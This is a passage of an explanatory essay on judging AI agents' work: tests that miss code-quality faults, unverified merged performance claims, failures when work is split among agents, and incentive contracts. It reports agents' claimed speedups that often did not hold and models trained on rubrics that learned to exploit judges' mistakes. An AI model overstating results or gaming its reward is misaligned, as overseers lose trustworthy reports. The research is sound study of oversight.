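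The comparison covered four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 cases, the agent completed fewer of the further tasks when it built on agent code, by up to 13 percentage points. It completed more in three cases and the same number in one. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better.

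Suppose the human version of a function returns an empty list when a file is missing, and the agent's version stops with an error. If no test tries a missing file, both versions pass. The difference matters only when the next piece of work relies on the empty list.

The experiment may favour the human code somewhat, because the further tasks and their tests come from the project's history, when programmers were building on that code. Patel and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and one benchmark had only 16 tasks that all four models could attempt. But both versions passed the same tests of the original functions, so those tests did not detect whatever caused the difference.

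### When maintainers miss what a test could catch

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes by agents that were meant to make software faster or use less memory. Speed is easy to put in a contract, because anyone with the program can time it, but only 11% of the changes included a performance test or benchmark.

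Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program handled inputs that no test covered. In another case, Devin reported cutting a calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers approved and merged the change within about an hour, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

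Maintainers seem to have relied on reputation, as the clients of India's software firms did. They accepted about a third of these changes when the agent had had little success in the project so far, and 70% when it had a good record there. Including a test made no detectable difference to acceptance. Qi and colleagues chose their 30 changes only from merged changes that altered a test, so the share that worked could be different among the rest.

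Maintainers here accepted a claim that a simple test would have disproved, whereas those in METR's study noticed problems that the tests had missed. Overall judgement works best alongside checks, because a person reading code can recognise poor design but can't see how fast the code runs.

### Why the verdicts differ

METR studied code as it left the agent, while the field studies mostly looked at code that someone had already chosen to keep. This selection alone can make agents' code look almost as good as people's. Suppose agents and people each submit 100 changes that pass the tests, and 40 of the agents' changes and 20 of the people's are poor. If maintainers reject nine out of ten poor changes and keep all the good ones, they reject 36 changes from agents and 18 from people. They merge 64 changes from agents, 4 of them poor, and 82 from people, 2 of them poor. The difference in the share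 of poor work drops from 20 percentage points to about 4.

The studies also define failure differently. A maintainer may refuse a clumsy change that would have run for years without trouble. A project won't revert a flawed change unless it is bad enough to undo. A line may survive because it is well written or because nobody uses it. Xia and Miller would have found little difference between agents and people if they had counted how many lines changed without looking at why.

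Even studies of the same question can disagree because they measure differently. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways to see how much such choices matter. One choice is whether to include *vendored* code, which projects copy in from elsewhere and often replace all at once. It made up 34% of the lines that people added but less than 4% of those from agents. When it was included, 50% of people's lines later changed, compared with 30% when it was left out, so agents' code looked much more durable by comparison.

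People's code generally changed sooner than code from agents that work under a programmer's supervision, mostly Copilot. The choices affected the size of this difference but hardly ever its direction. Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses when every line was treated as independent, but in only three after allowing for lines in the same project often changing together. Rahman and colleagues got about as many such results when they assigned the labels "Devin" and "human" at random.

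They also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They again found no significant difference in how often the code changed, but the result on bug fixes depended on how they defined a bug fix. Keyword searches can badly misclassify changes. In an earlier analysis, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their changes. The higher rate of bug fixes in AI code is therefore plausible but not settled.

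Reviewers may also judge code by its author. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 85% of respondents said they would accept a person's change to documentation without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks, but 67% said the same of an AI's change. For tidying up code, the figures were 86% and 74%. Authorship may matter less than these gaps suggest, because the question about AI always came second and had slightly different wording. METR reduced the risk of reviewers judging code by its author by hiding who wrote it, though its maintainers may have recognised some patterns typical of the AI's code.

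### Work outside software

METR suspects that similar gaps exist on benchmarks of other professional work, such as GDPval-AA and UpBench, but it has tested only software. The closest parallel is the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues on medical and scientific questions, where judges without the rubric preferred the answers the model gave before training.

The gap may be larger for work like the insulation brief than for software. A test suite runs the program, so it checks at least part of what the program is for, whereas checking a brief's citations and page limits doesn't test its advice at all. Software also has maintainers who know the project, will have to keep working with the code, and can reject it. The department's officials may have less time and knowledge, and may never find out whether the advice was good.

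But some of the maintainers' objections don't apply to a policy brief. Awkward phrasing in a brief matters less than awkward code, because nobody has to keep extending the brief. Measuring the gap would require housing experts to judge AI-written briefs that had all passed the same checks, alongside briefs by people as a baseline, without knowing who wrote each one.

### Did rewarding the tests cause the gap?

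METR's results show that tests miss faults that matter to maintainers, but not that effort shifted from code quality to passing tests. The agents never saw the tests, so they couldn't write code to suit them. Any harm from the reward must have occurred earlier, in training. Unlike some of the training experiments, METR didn't compare models that had received different rewards.

The gap may have causes other than effort diversion. An agent may not know that a project prefers one way of printing warnings, because the issue it is working on doesn't mention it. A conscientious newcomer could make the same mistake in good faith. The agent may also lack the skill to write better code, or it may have needed just one comment from a reviewer. A maintainer who sees only the finished change can't distinguish these cases from effort diversion.

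If training on tests had steadily drawn effort away from quality, newer models should have passed more tests but written worse code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than Claude Opus 4 and passed slightly more tests, but its code had fewer quality problems. This also counts against the simplest version of that theory, but doesn't rule it out. The developer may have rewarded quality directly too, and quality might have improved faster without the rewards for passing tests.

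A direct experiment would take two copies of the same model and train only one with rewards for passing tests. Maintainers would then compare the code each copy wrote for issues that both had solved, without knowing which copy wrote it. If they preferred the code from the copy without those rewards, the rewards would be the likely cause of the difference.

Splitting up the work can't explain the gap METR found either. A single agent handled each issue from start to finish, and the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average.

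## Can the whole fail when every piece passes and nobody cuts corners?

Each of METR's agents worked alone, so that study can't show what happens when several agents share a job. Sharing a job adds a risk that has nothing to do with rewards, because good pieces can fit together badly. To see how much this can cost, write the value of the whole as

value = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ + (the sum of wᵢⱼ over all pairs)

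Each v is the value of one piece by itself. Each w is a *pair term*, the value that the fit between two pieces adds or takes away. A check on a single piece can test only its v.

Suppose four agents each write one part of the insulation brief. All four parts pass their checks and are worth 10 each, or 40 in total. The pairs fit together as follows.

| Pair | Fit | Pair term |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and summaries | Each summary matches its study | 0 |
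| Sources and cost estimate | The studies cover houses, the estimate covers flats | −8 |
| Sources and recommendation | The recommendation concerns tenants, the studies leave them out | −12 |
| Summaries and cost estimate | They measure savings in different units | −3 |
| Summaries and recommendation | No conflict | 0 |
| Cost estimate and recommendation | They disagree about who pays for the work | −9 |

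The pair terms add up to −32, so the brief is worth only 8, even though nobody padded a list or skipped a page. Making every part 10% better would raise the value to 12. Replacing the studies with equally good ones on rented flats would remove two of the mismatches and raise the value to 28.

Pair terms can be large even when each piece is a single number. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes different language models answering related forecasting questions. In the worst case, Claude gave a statement a probability of 84% and Llama gave its opposite 89%. Either figure might look reasonable alone, but the two should add up to 100%.

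A principal can check pairs of pieces as well as single pieces if it knows what to look for. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pieces, as in Wang and Huang's count of tool interactions, and an important pair is easy to overlook, as happened with HealthCare.gov's account system.

Checking every pair of pieces can still miss a conflict. Suppose three agents each propose a measure costing £40 million, and the department has £100 million to spend. Any two of the measures fit the budget, but all three together don't. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a team of AI agents with this problem. Each agent has good reasons for every run it makes, but no agent is responsible for the team's limit, and the team spends about three times its budget. To cover such cases, the formula would need terms for groups of three or more.

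### Where to divide the work

Pair terms are small in systems that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called *nearly decomposable* in 1962, meaning that their parts interact much more strongly within themselves than with one another. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. You can therefore predict one room's temperature over an hour while ignoring the other rooms, and over a week you need only their average temperatures.

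A task is nearly decomposable if the principal can divide it so that the large pair terms fall inside the pieces. Suppose an agent that writes two parts of the brief notices and fixes any mismatch between them. The brief's value then depends on which parts are given to the same agent.

| Division | Mismatches left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 0 | 40 |
| One writes the summaries, another writes the rest | −3 | 37 |
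| One handles sources and summaries, another costs and recommendation | −23 | 17 |
| Four agents write one part each | −32 | 8 |

Both middle rows use two agents, but one division is worth more than twice as much as the other. The second division looks more natural because it separates gathering evidence from using it.

The table may overstate how well a single agent does, because on a long job the agent can lose track of what it has read and miss some mismatches. The department also can't know these numbers beforehand, since it discovers most mismatches only when the parts clash, and some even later. Someone who measured Simon's building for only a few minutes would conclude that the rooms had no effect on each other. A department that judges a brief on the day it arrives could likewise miss how its parts affect each other.

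### Are people bad at dividing hard problems?

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most hard problems can't be split into nearly independent parts in any way that people can find. He was criticizing factored cognition and similar plans, which aim to get trustworthy answers from a huge tree of human-like workers who each have only a little time.

Wentworth argued from ordinary experience in companies. A business owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a trained lawyer. Product designers and engineers have the same difficulty. Companies would profit greatly from solving this problem, so Wentworth took its persistence as a sign that it is hard. In the discussion after the post, Wentworth accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some work well. But Wentworth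 argued that a plan that has to divide every hard problem fails if even one crucial part can't be divided.

Wentworth called the post a deliberately one-sided rant, and its evidence is mostly anecdotal. The comparison with an owner who is also a lawyer favours undivided work because that person has two people's training. Where no such person exists, an owner and a lawyer working together may be the best available option. The point about a single indivisible part is stronger, but it applies only to plans that must divide that part. A principal could divide the work that divides easily and give the rest to one capable agent. The contract-first rule allows this only if the principal can verify the result precisely.

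The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that economists' explanations of how firms are organised and why markets fail depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear, and it would be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist. Copies of one agent would share a goal, so human organisations may be a poor guide to how they would perform. Dai doubted the tree of workers for other reasons, but he mainly objected to Wentworth's confidence.

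The reply is right that effort diversion, hold-up and the contractor's harmful savings would not occur if agents wanted exactly what the principal wants. But it goes too far as a description of economics, which also studies failures among agents with no conflicting interests. In Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams, members share one goal but know different things, and the team still loses value when communication is costly. The four agents who wrote the brief had no conflicting interests either. Using copies of one agent therefore removes conflicting interests as a cause of failure, but the copies can still fail because they know different things and communication is costly.

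Wentworth answered that organisations also struggle with *credit assignment*, or working out which contributions made a result good or bad. Prices help with this, even among people who would never cheat, by showing how much something is worth to others. Another participant described a shared house where, during the pandemic, the housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They then let everyone do as they liked and pay the house for each unit of risk. They all trusted each other to report honestly, but the charge still saved them a great deal of negotiation.

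Dai accepted that finding out other people's costs takes a lot of work, but pointed out that a tree of copies would have plenty of labour to do it. In real organisations people also distort credit in their own favour, so we can't tell from experience at work how hard the problem would be without that distortion. Wentworth replied that startups of about twenty people had plenty of coordination problems even though colleagues weren't trying to distort credit.

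Dai has the stronger case on the evidence, since recollections of a few startups can't separate the two causes. But extra labour helps only if the workers can find out what they are missing. *Global Coherence* proves that if an agent could be in any of k situations that look the same to it, and each requires a different action, no amount of reasoning lets it guarantee a success rate above 1/k. For example, an agent told to find twenty insulation studies sees the same instruction whether the department is worried about tenants or homeowners. If the two correct lists have no studies in common, neither the agent nor a thousand copies of it with the same instruction can guarantee better than one chance in two without asking the department which group it is worried about.

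Wentworth also argued that a worker deep in the tree might ignore its task and return a message that it says the person at the top urgently needs to hear. If the message is persuasive, each layer passes it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top would be the most persuasive of an enormous number, even if every worker meant well.

Suppose each worker has ten assistants, so the fourth level has 10,000 workers, and one in a thousand of them returns an alarming but false claim. Three layers of workers then decide whether to pass these ten claims up. If each layer passes on 90% of them, about seven reach the top. If each layer catches half, only about one does, but that figure assumes the layers make independent mistakes. If the workers were copies of one another and all believed the same false claims, the second and third layers would catch nothing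 the first had missed, and five would reach the top.

The failure this argument describes is possible, but it depends on how well each layer checks the claims it receives, and neither side had measurements. Another participant argued that developers could work out one careful procedure for dividing work and use it for every copy of the AI, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that anyone relying on it should test it on people first.

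### Early tests with people and books

Ought had run some tests of this kind by the time of the post. In one, people took turns on a hard programming puzzle, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes in a shared document for the next person. According to a participant whose account reached Wentworth, people spent most of their turns catching up and often repeated each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

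This story is second-hand, although Wentworth thought it broadly matched Ought's published results. One researcher who was more hopeful about dividing problems had predicted the failure, because explaining an idea can take longer than a turn lasted. The same researcher expected thirty-minute turns to work much better. If catching up takes four minutes each turn, an hour of useful work takes five hours in five-minute turns, but about 70 minutes in thirty-minute turns. The relay therefore shows that a piece can be too small to be worth explaining, but it doesn't show that larger pieces would fail. Dividing the work suited Ought's experiment on the ice aircraft carrier better, because two short quotations contained most of what people needed to compare.

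Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger test, using models to summarize books. People read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% got a 5. Most of the others scored lower. Even the better ones often read like a list of events instead of a coherent account of the book.

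One would expect this kind of incoherence from pair terms. Whether a locked drawer in chapter 2 belongs in the summary depends on what someone finds in it in chapter 30, but the model summarised chapter 2 without seeing chapter 30. However, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the incoherence came from dividing the books, because the model was far weaker than today's and might have written a poor summary even if it had read the whole book at once.

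### A million steps without an error

Four years later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported success on a different kind of task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the best reasoning models working alone could usually manage five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

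Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. The copy received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next copy. For each move, a program collected answers from several copies until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

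If each copy is right with probability p, the answer needs a lead of k votes and the task has s steps, then the chance of a perfect result is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The formula assumes that copies make independent errors and that each step has only one tempting wrong answer. For the 20-disk puzzle, it gives these chances.

| Lead required | Each copy errs 1% of the time | Each copy errs 0.1% of the time |
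|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | Over 99.9% |

One or two extra votes can turn certain failure into near-certain success if the copies rarely make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 of the steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few steps were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

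The division worked because the position of the disks contains everything the next copy needs. The copy that makes move 600,000 doesn't need a record of the earlier moves. Each move also has a definite right answer once the strategy is fixed. Small pair terms don't explain this success, because the moves depend on each other completely and a single wrong one ruins everything after it.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied that strategy in every prompt, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could find one. They draw this distinction themselves and leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into steps this simple. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, their agents also had to decide how to divide the work. The results were promising, but multiplication, too, is a task that people already know how to break into steps.

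### Which tasks gain from division

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) test more varied work in *When to Use Subagents*. They draw a finished job as a network, linking each step to every later step that relies on it. A link is a *bridge edge* if removing it would split the network in two. In the insulation brief, the layout work might rely only on the final text, so a single link joins it to the rest and a separate agent can do it easily. The recommendation relies on the sources, the summaries and the costs, which also rely on each other, so removing any one link would not separate it.

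Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods for dividing work among agents. They also tested their own method, which starts a new agent only where it predicts a bridge. All of them used the same model. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Work | One agent | Existing methods | Division at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
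| Writing a software project | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

Splitting the work hurt results on the two kinds of programming work unless the splits were carefully placed, and even then it helped very little. It usually helped with research reports and everyday tasks. The pattern was much the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. When Yuan and colleagues examined the finished jobs, they found fewer bridges in the programming work.

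Effort diversion is unlikely to explain these differences, because every column used the same model and no agent earned a reward for its own part. Any habits the model had learned in training were also present when it did the undivided job.

Dividing the work among more agents helped only up to a point. On the everyday tasks, the score was 62.5 with at most two agents, 71.8 with four and 64.0 with six, and six agents used almost twice as much input text as four. The tasks had 2.8 bridges on average, which would divide them into about four parts. Letting agents create agents of their own lowered the score from 71.8 to 66.4, and a third level lowered it to 63.2. These results are a problem for the contract-first rule, which sets no limit on the number of parts or levels.

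Dividing in the wrong place also seems to do more harm than missing a good place to divide. Yuan and colleagues found that a method's results depended more on avoiding false bridges than on finding all the real ones. When a method identified a bridge that didn't exist, an agent could be left waiting for information that never came.

The gain on research reports is encouraging for work like the insulation brief. But the score is the share of expert-based criteria that a report meets, and a report could meet most of them even if its parts contradict each other.

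### What disappears when one agent instructs another

Quality can suffer even when a task divides perfectly. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists of independent facts, such as the release years of five books. No answer affects any other, so every pair term between the answers is zero. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web for all the facts. In another, the same model had to assign each fact to a fresh copy of itself, which searched the web and reported back.

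Stojanovska and colleagues compared delegation with a single agent, using four models from 2025 and four kinds of facts, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. Delegation lowered accuracy in 21 of the 32 comparisons, raised it in ten and made no difference in one. On older facts, the single agent and delegation both averaged 77%. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and delegation 66%. GPT-5's accuracy fell the most, from 89% to 35% on economic growth rates for 2025, while a small Qwen model did better with delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

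One cause was that the delegating model changed the question. A user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 mistook the title for a Lord Huron song of the same name and told a copy of itself to find the song's release year. The copy answered 2015, which was correct for the song. A check that compared the answer with the instruction would have passed it, although it was wrong for the user. The error arose between the user's request and the instruction to the copy, a pair that the brief's table left out.

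Information also got lost when copies reported back to the delegating model. When a website blocked a page, a single agent still got about 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% under delegation, perhaps because the single agent could see what had failed and look elsewhere. The delegating model saw only a copy's final answer, so it sometimes sent another copy to the same blocked site. Telling the copies to report such failures helped only a little. The delegating model also occasionally rejected a good answer. In one case, it concluded that a book had come out in 2022, although its copy had correctly reported 2016.

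Both sides of each exchange were the same model with the same goal, which is close to the situation Dai had in mind. The results support Wentworth's view that shared interests are not enough. They don't show that copies must fail, because these models had no training in delegation and no chance to improve their procedure through practice.

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured a loss simple enough for a program to count. In the benchmark, a model interviews a simulated customer and then builds an AI agent for that customer's business. In one version, an orchestrator conducts the interview and writes instructions for a separate coding agent, which doesn't see the interview itself. In three of the seven tasks, the finished product receives documents in a data field called "file_data". If the coding agent doesn't know that name, the product it builds won't find the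 documents.

In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator knew the name but failed to pass it on. In 24 of these, the task was to review documents for policy violations, and those builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others on that task. Part of the gap exists because weaker models failed to pass on the name more often. GPT-OSS-120B did so in eight of its 18 relevant builds, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in four each, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in none.

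Srivastava and colleagues also ran three of the models in their makers' own coding programs, where the agent that writes the code can read the specification itself. All of those builds read the documents successfully. So the hand-off caused the loss, but a sufficiently capable model could avoid it. The audit checked only for field names because a program can search for them. It would not have detected an orchestrator's failure to mention that a customer cared more about one kind of violation than another.

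The same weakness appears when access rules force agents to divide the work. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, each with access only to its own systems. Many models could perform the individual actions but succeeded much less often when a job had to pass through several agents. In an earlier analysis, reviewed in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues studied failures in seven systems that divide work among agents. They attributed about 42% of failures to unclear roles and other design faults, 37% to breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions, and the remaining fifth to poor verification and stopping at the wrong time.

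### What the next agent needs to know

The successes are mostly tasks where one agent can give the next everything it needs in a short message, or where both can see the same thing. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes another example, a system that divides tasks on an Android phone between a planner, an executor and other components, and verifies each action. It completed every task in its benchmark. The phone's screen usually shows what the earlier steps have done, as the position of the disks does in the Towers of Hanoi.

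Voting among copies of a model helps only if the copies have the right information. A hundred copies of GPT-5 would probably have agreed on 2015 for the song. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by planting faults in a chain of calculations performed by Claude. The model always recovered when a calculating tool failed, by doing the sum itself, but it never recovered from a corrupted intermediate result, and trying again only reproduced the error. The test shows why repeating a step can't correct a false premise, but it reveals little about how far errors spread in ordinary work, because a wrong number has to carry through a chain of arithmetic.

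Someone has to notice when a premise is missing or false, usually by asking a question. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examines conversations in which two models each hold part of the information needed to solve a puzzle. In some failures, every message was well formed but neither model asked for the information it lacked. In others, the pair committed to an answer before either had stated the combined information. A reviewer who checked each message separately would have found nothing wrong.

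Models are still worse than people at asking about requirements. In the benchmark by Srivastava and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 drew out 65% of what the simulated customer knew about them, the most of any model, while people drew out 83%. When the researchers put all the requirements in the task description, the average scores of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by 7 to 20 points. There were only three builds per task, so some of that rise could be chance.

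The department could prevent one of these failures in the insulation brief by adding a sentence about tenants to every instruction, but only if it knew in advance that tenants mattered. If the gap is discovered only when an agent reads on page 14 that the researchers excluded rented flats, that agent has to recognise that the line is important and tell whoever is writing the recommendation. An agent writing the whole brief would also have to recognise that the line is important, but wouldn't need to tell anyone else.

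## Which arrangements protect the quality of the whole, and what do they cost?

The agent that finds the line on page 14 needs a reason to report it and someone who will act on the report. Weaker rewards and internalised concern affect the agent's reason to report, and an integrator can act on what it reports. Judging the finished brief or using a longer list of criteria can help with either need, if the judge notices the problem or the list covers it.

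### Weaker rewards for the checked pieces

A smaller reward for passing a check gives agents less reason to neglect the rest of the job. This helps only when agents are diverting effort toward the check. An agent that has never heard of the tenants still won't know about them if the department pays less for each study.

Lowering the reward for checked work can raise the value of the whole, but the agent then does less of that work. In the two-task example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, halving the reward from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the value of the whole from 1.33 to 1.41 but cut measured effort by a quarter. If the agent had no internalised concern, the lower reward would only reduce its effort.

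In training, a developer can get a similar effect by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on a small model trained with rubrics to answer medical questions. It measured *appropriateness*, whether an answer got the main decision right for the patient, using criteria that doctors had written and the training had not used. Without the penalty, training lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A penalty strong enough to prevent this fall also prevented most of the learning.

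The developer can also stop training early, but in a repeat of that experiment appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, which left little time to stop. The decline can be slower. Mahmoud and colleagues found that with a weak judge, quality peaked partway through training. They could locate the peak without using better judges, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the same answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. The two sets of probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the peak. This method can detect that a model has begun to exploit a judge's mistakes, but not that it is neglecting something the rubric leaves out.

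### An integrator answerable for the combined result

An integrator's job is to make the pieces fit together. When four agents wrote the insulation brief separately, mismatches reduced its value from 40 to 8. An integrator who repaired half of that loss would raise the value to 24, and so would be worth up to 16 to the department.

The integrator has to understand every piece, which repeats some of the work. If four agents each work for ten hours and the integrator needs three hours to absorb each agent's work, the job takes 52 hours of work instead of 40. Giving closely linked parts to one agent may take less work.

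The evidence from practice is limited. HealthCare.gov recovered after CMS appointed an integrator, but CMS changed much else at the same time. Giving an integrator responsibility also has little effect unless someone can tell a good brief from a bad one. An integrator that is rewarded when the brief passes the four checks has no more reason than the other agents to ask about tenants. So the department still needs a way to judge the brief as a whole.

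### Judging the finished work

Someone who reads the whole brief can object to faults that no contract mentions. This can reduce both losses, because agents have less reason to pad the list if a reader may notice, and the reader may see that pieces written honestly don't fit together. But no court can verify an opinion, so a principal could call good work poor to avoid paying for it.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyses when workers can trust a bonus that depends on the employer's judgement. One of its examples is Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, which paid piece rates. But in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgements of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

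In their model, effort raises both the chance of a valuable result and the chance of a good score on an objective measure. On some days it raises the score more than the value, and on other days less. The variance of this link, v, is the measure's distortion. The firm pays a bonus β for a good score and promises a bonus b for a valuable result, each as a fraction of what the result is worth. Given b, the best objective bonus is

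β = (1 − b) / (1 + v)

The firm keeps its promise only if breaking it would cost more in future profit than the bonus. A worker whom the firm has cheated never trusts such a promise again, but may still work for the objective bonus. The largest promise the worker can believe is then

b = 2 − 4γr(1 + v)/v

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1, and 0 if it gives less than 0. Here r is the firm's discount rate per period and γ is the cost of effort. The table uses r = 0.05 and γ = 3. Gains are percentages of what ideal effort would bring.

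| Distortion v | Gain from the measure alone | Bonus for judged value, b | Bonus for the measure, β | Gain with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.53 | 79% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 98% |
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The best outcome occurs with the worst measure. With a fairly good measure, the firm has something to fall back on if it breaks its promise, so the worker doesn't believe the promise. But Baker and colleagues also found that if the measure is too poor to support a profitable contract by itself, improving it makes the relationship more valuable, and the worker can then believe a larger promise.

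This trust problem largely disappears in AI training, because a program applies the reward whether or not the model predicts it. It still arises when the department hires a firm or a housing specialist, who must believe that the department will pay for good advice even when it is unwelcome.

The figures also depend on the assumption that both sides can judge the result perfectly. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, studied what happens when judges have limited time. At a German retail bank with more than 250 branches, branch managers divided a bonus among their staff without access to individual sales figures. In July 2003 the bank gave the managers of 23 branches figures for the profit from each employee's sales and told them to base the bonus on those figures.

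Profit rose by about 2% in those branches. Loan sales, which made up over 90% of profit, did not change significantly overall, while profit from investment products rose by about 18%. The results also depended on branch size.

| Branch size | Loans | Investment products | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 employees | Down 2.8% | Up 28% | No significant change |
| More than 6 employees | No significant change | Up 15% | Up 2.6% |

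Manthei and Sliwka suggest that managers had focused on loans and paid little attention to other products, so their staff did the same. Employees in the larger branches could specialise, but in the small ones everyone sold everything, so time spent on investment products left less time for loans.

Their model of attention also applies to an official who reads briefs. Suppose sound advice matters three times as much as clear writing, and that after an hour spent judging either quality, the official's error varies as much as that quality does between briefs. An official with up to two hours per brief then spends all of that time on soundness, so agents have no incentive to write clearly. With four hours, the official spends half an hour on clarity, and the incentive to write clearly is a third of its full strength. Judging the whole can therefore also divert effort toward whatever the judge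 has time to examine.

With only 23 branches, the estimates are imprecise, and there are other possible explanations. For example, managers may have used the time they saved to sell more themselves. Staff also seem to have delayed some sales until the new figures counted. And profit doesn't show whether customers needed what they bought.

### Does one overall score control only one quality?

The bank did better by combining everything an employee sold into one figure. Wang and Huang argue that a single score can't control many qualities. If a judge considers everything but reports one number, they say, the agent gets only one dimension of feedback and can improve in only one direction, which leaves all the others uncontrolled.

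Their own equations contradict this. The agent gives weight λ to the score and 1 − λ to the principal's true value. If the score equals that value, the agent's objective is

λ × value + (1 − λ) × value = value

It therefore divides its effort exactly as the principal wants, however many qualities there are. The score rises fastest in a direction that mixes all the qualities. A small change at right angles to that direction affects neither the score nor the value, so the principal has no reason to control it.

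The table returns to the earlier example of three equally valuable qualities, with λ at 0.5.

| Evaluation | Effort on A, B and C | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| One score, A + B + C | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0% |
| Two checks, on A and B, with a reward of 1 each | 44%, 44%, 11% | 4% |
| One score, 10A + B + C | 94%, 3%, 3% | 24% |
| Three checks, with rewards of 10, 1 and 1 | 94%, 3%, 3% | 24% |

The last two rows match because training normally adds separate rewards together. A rubric with twenty criteria usually reaches the training algorithm as one number per answer, so the result depends on how well that number reflects the answer's value.

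Wang and Huang's remark does point to a real drawback. A single score doesn't show which quality needs work, so a model may need more attempts to learn from it. Also, no real judge knows the principal's true value. A judge who is too impressed by confident prose will give it higher scores, so training will teach the model to write that way.

### Longer and changing lists of criteria

Writing more criteria reduces effort diversion for every quality they cover. A criterion can also protect the fit between pieces, for example by requiring the evidence to come from the same households the recommendation is about. But someone has to think of and write each criterion, which took maintainers over 40 hours per task for FrontierCode.

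Criteria can be very useful to a judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions with several kinds of reward. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a model answer to compare | 31.7% |
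| Overall grade, with AI-written criteria in view | 35.9% |
| Overall grade, with human-written criteria in view | 34.8% |

The AI wrote its criteria from good reference answers, and without those answers the score was 32.0%. In a separate comparison, criteria written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "is concise". HealthBench also grades with criteria, so it may favour this kind of training, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose too.

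These gains can come with worse answers overall. In one of the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78%. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90% of the rubric's weight. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead or ramble. The trained model met more of the criteria for what to include, but slightly fewer of those for avoiding errors and other faults.

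*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the harm to adding up the criteria. The researchers kept the wording the same and changed only how the judge combined the criteria. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training.

| How the judge combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
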